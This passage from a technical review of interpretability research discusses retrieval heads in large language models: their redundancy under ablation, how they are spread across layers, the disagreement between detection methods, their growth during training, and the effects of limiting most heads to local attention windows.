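| Extra loss of recall, Mistral-7B | 0.5 points | 22.5 points | 69 points |

A test that stopped at 30% would have found almost nothing, although the same heads were indispensable as a group.

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) observed the replacement directly. When they switched off the heads that were copying a given token in Llama-3.1-8B, other heads began to copy it. These substitutes were not enough to maintain accuracy, which was zero with 20 heads switched off.

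Redundancy may also explain a result that seems to show retrieval happening in the early layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether the model could look up the value paired with a key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference.

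The first layers prepare the vectors that all later layers use, so removing them would break retrieval whichever layers perform it. If the retrieval heads are spread over several later layers, removing one layer leaves most of them in place. The scoring method may also contribute, since Song and colleagues scored this task by the probabilities the model assigned to given answers. On a general knowledge test, that method also showed damage only when the earliest layers were removed, but middle and deep layers mattered considerably when the model had to write out its answer.

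### Depth and stability

In the Qwen3 models that *Full Attention Strikes Back* examines, retrieval heads are concentrated in the second half of the layers. This limits what we can conclude from the small contributions that Csordás and colleagues measured there. On short mathematics problems, these heads may have little to retrieve, so their average output is small, but answering a question about a long document can depend on them.

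Each head's score hardly varied between documents in these Qwen3 models, and one long text was enough to identify the retrieval heads. Further training also changes the scores little. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between a base model's scores and those of versions adapted to long texts or conversation.

Within a single answer, however, the active heads change from step to step. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lin and colleagues found an average of 13 heads copying at each step, but 238 heads did so at least once. A head's average score can be the same in every document even if the head is active for only some of the words.

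Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the test. Bayram compared two detection methods on Qwen2.5-7B, and only 22% of the heads selected by either method were selected by both. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) cites evidence that heads found by copying tests carry over poorly to other kinds of text. It also notes that these tests can miss heads that find relevant passages without copying from them.

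The number of retrieval heads can also rise suddenly during training. Across 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, it stayed around 100 for the first two trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. In other tests, Bayram found only 81 to 95 in the finished model, and the count varies with text length and threshold, so the jump is more informative than the exact numbers. The evidence for the jump comes from a single training run.

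The number of retrieval heads may depend less on a model's total number of heads than one would expect. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as models with more, narrower heads, and were better at retrieval.

### Distance and damage compared

Long distance and damage from blocking can occur separately, as these examples show:

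| | Blocking does serious damage | Blocking does little damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Long connections** | 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B: recall falls from 100% to zero | Layers 26, 29, 31 and 33 in Qwen3-4B: among the most attention to distant text, but not among the nine most useful |
| **Short connections** | Links from each line to its parent in Jin and colleagues' Qwen3-8B: accuracy falls to the level of guessing | No clear example |

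The case where long connections do little is the least certain. Tang and colleagues' method ranks these four layers below the best nine, but this does not show that their long connections are useless. The method also measures nothing the layers do while the model writes its answer.

The closest evidence on whether some short connections do little comes from a test of heads that stay local. *Full Attention Strikes Back* limits 85% of the heads in its Qwen3 models to a window of 8,192 tokens plus the first four tokens. After about 600 steps of further training, the models perform almost as well as before. This confirms that those heads can do without distant text, but nobody blocked their short connections, so the test doesn't show how much those connections matter.

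The result also depends on exempting enough heads. When 10% of the heads kept full access instead of 15%, accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 88.2% to 79.3%. Retraining matters too. An earlier method that limits the same share of heads to a window without retraining lowered the LongBench average only from 53.8 to 53.0, but the score on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several passages, fell from 38.3 to 29.2.
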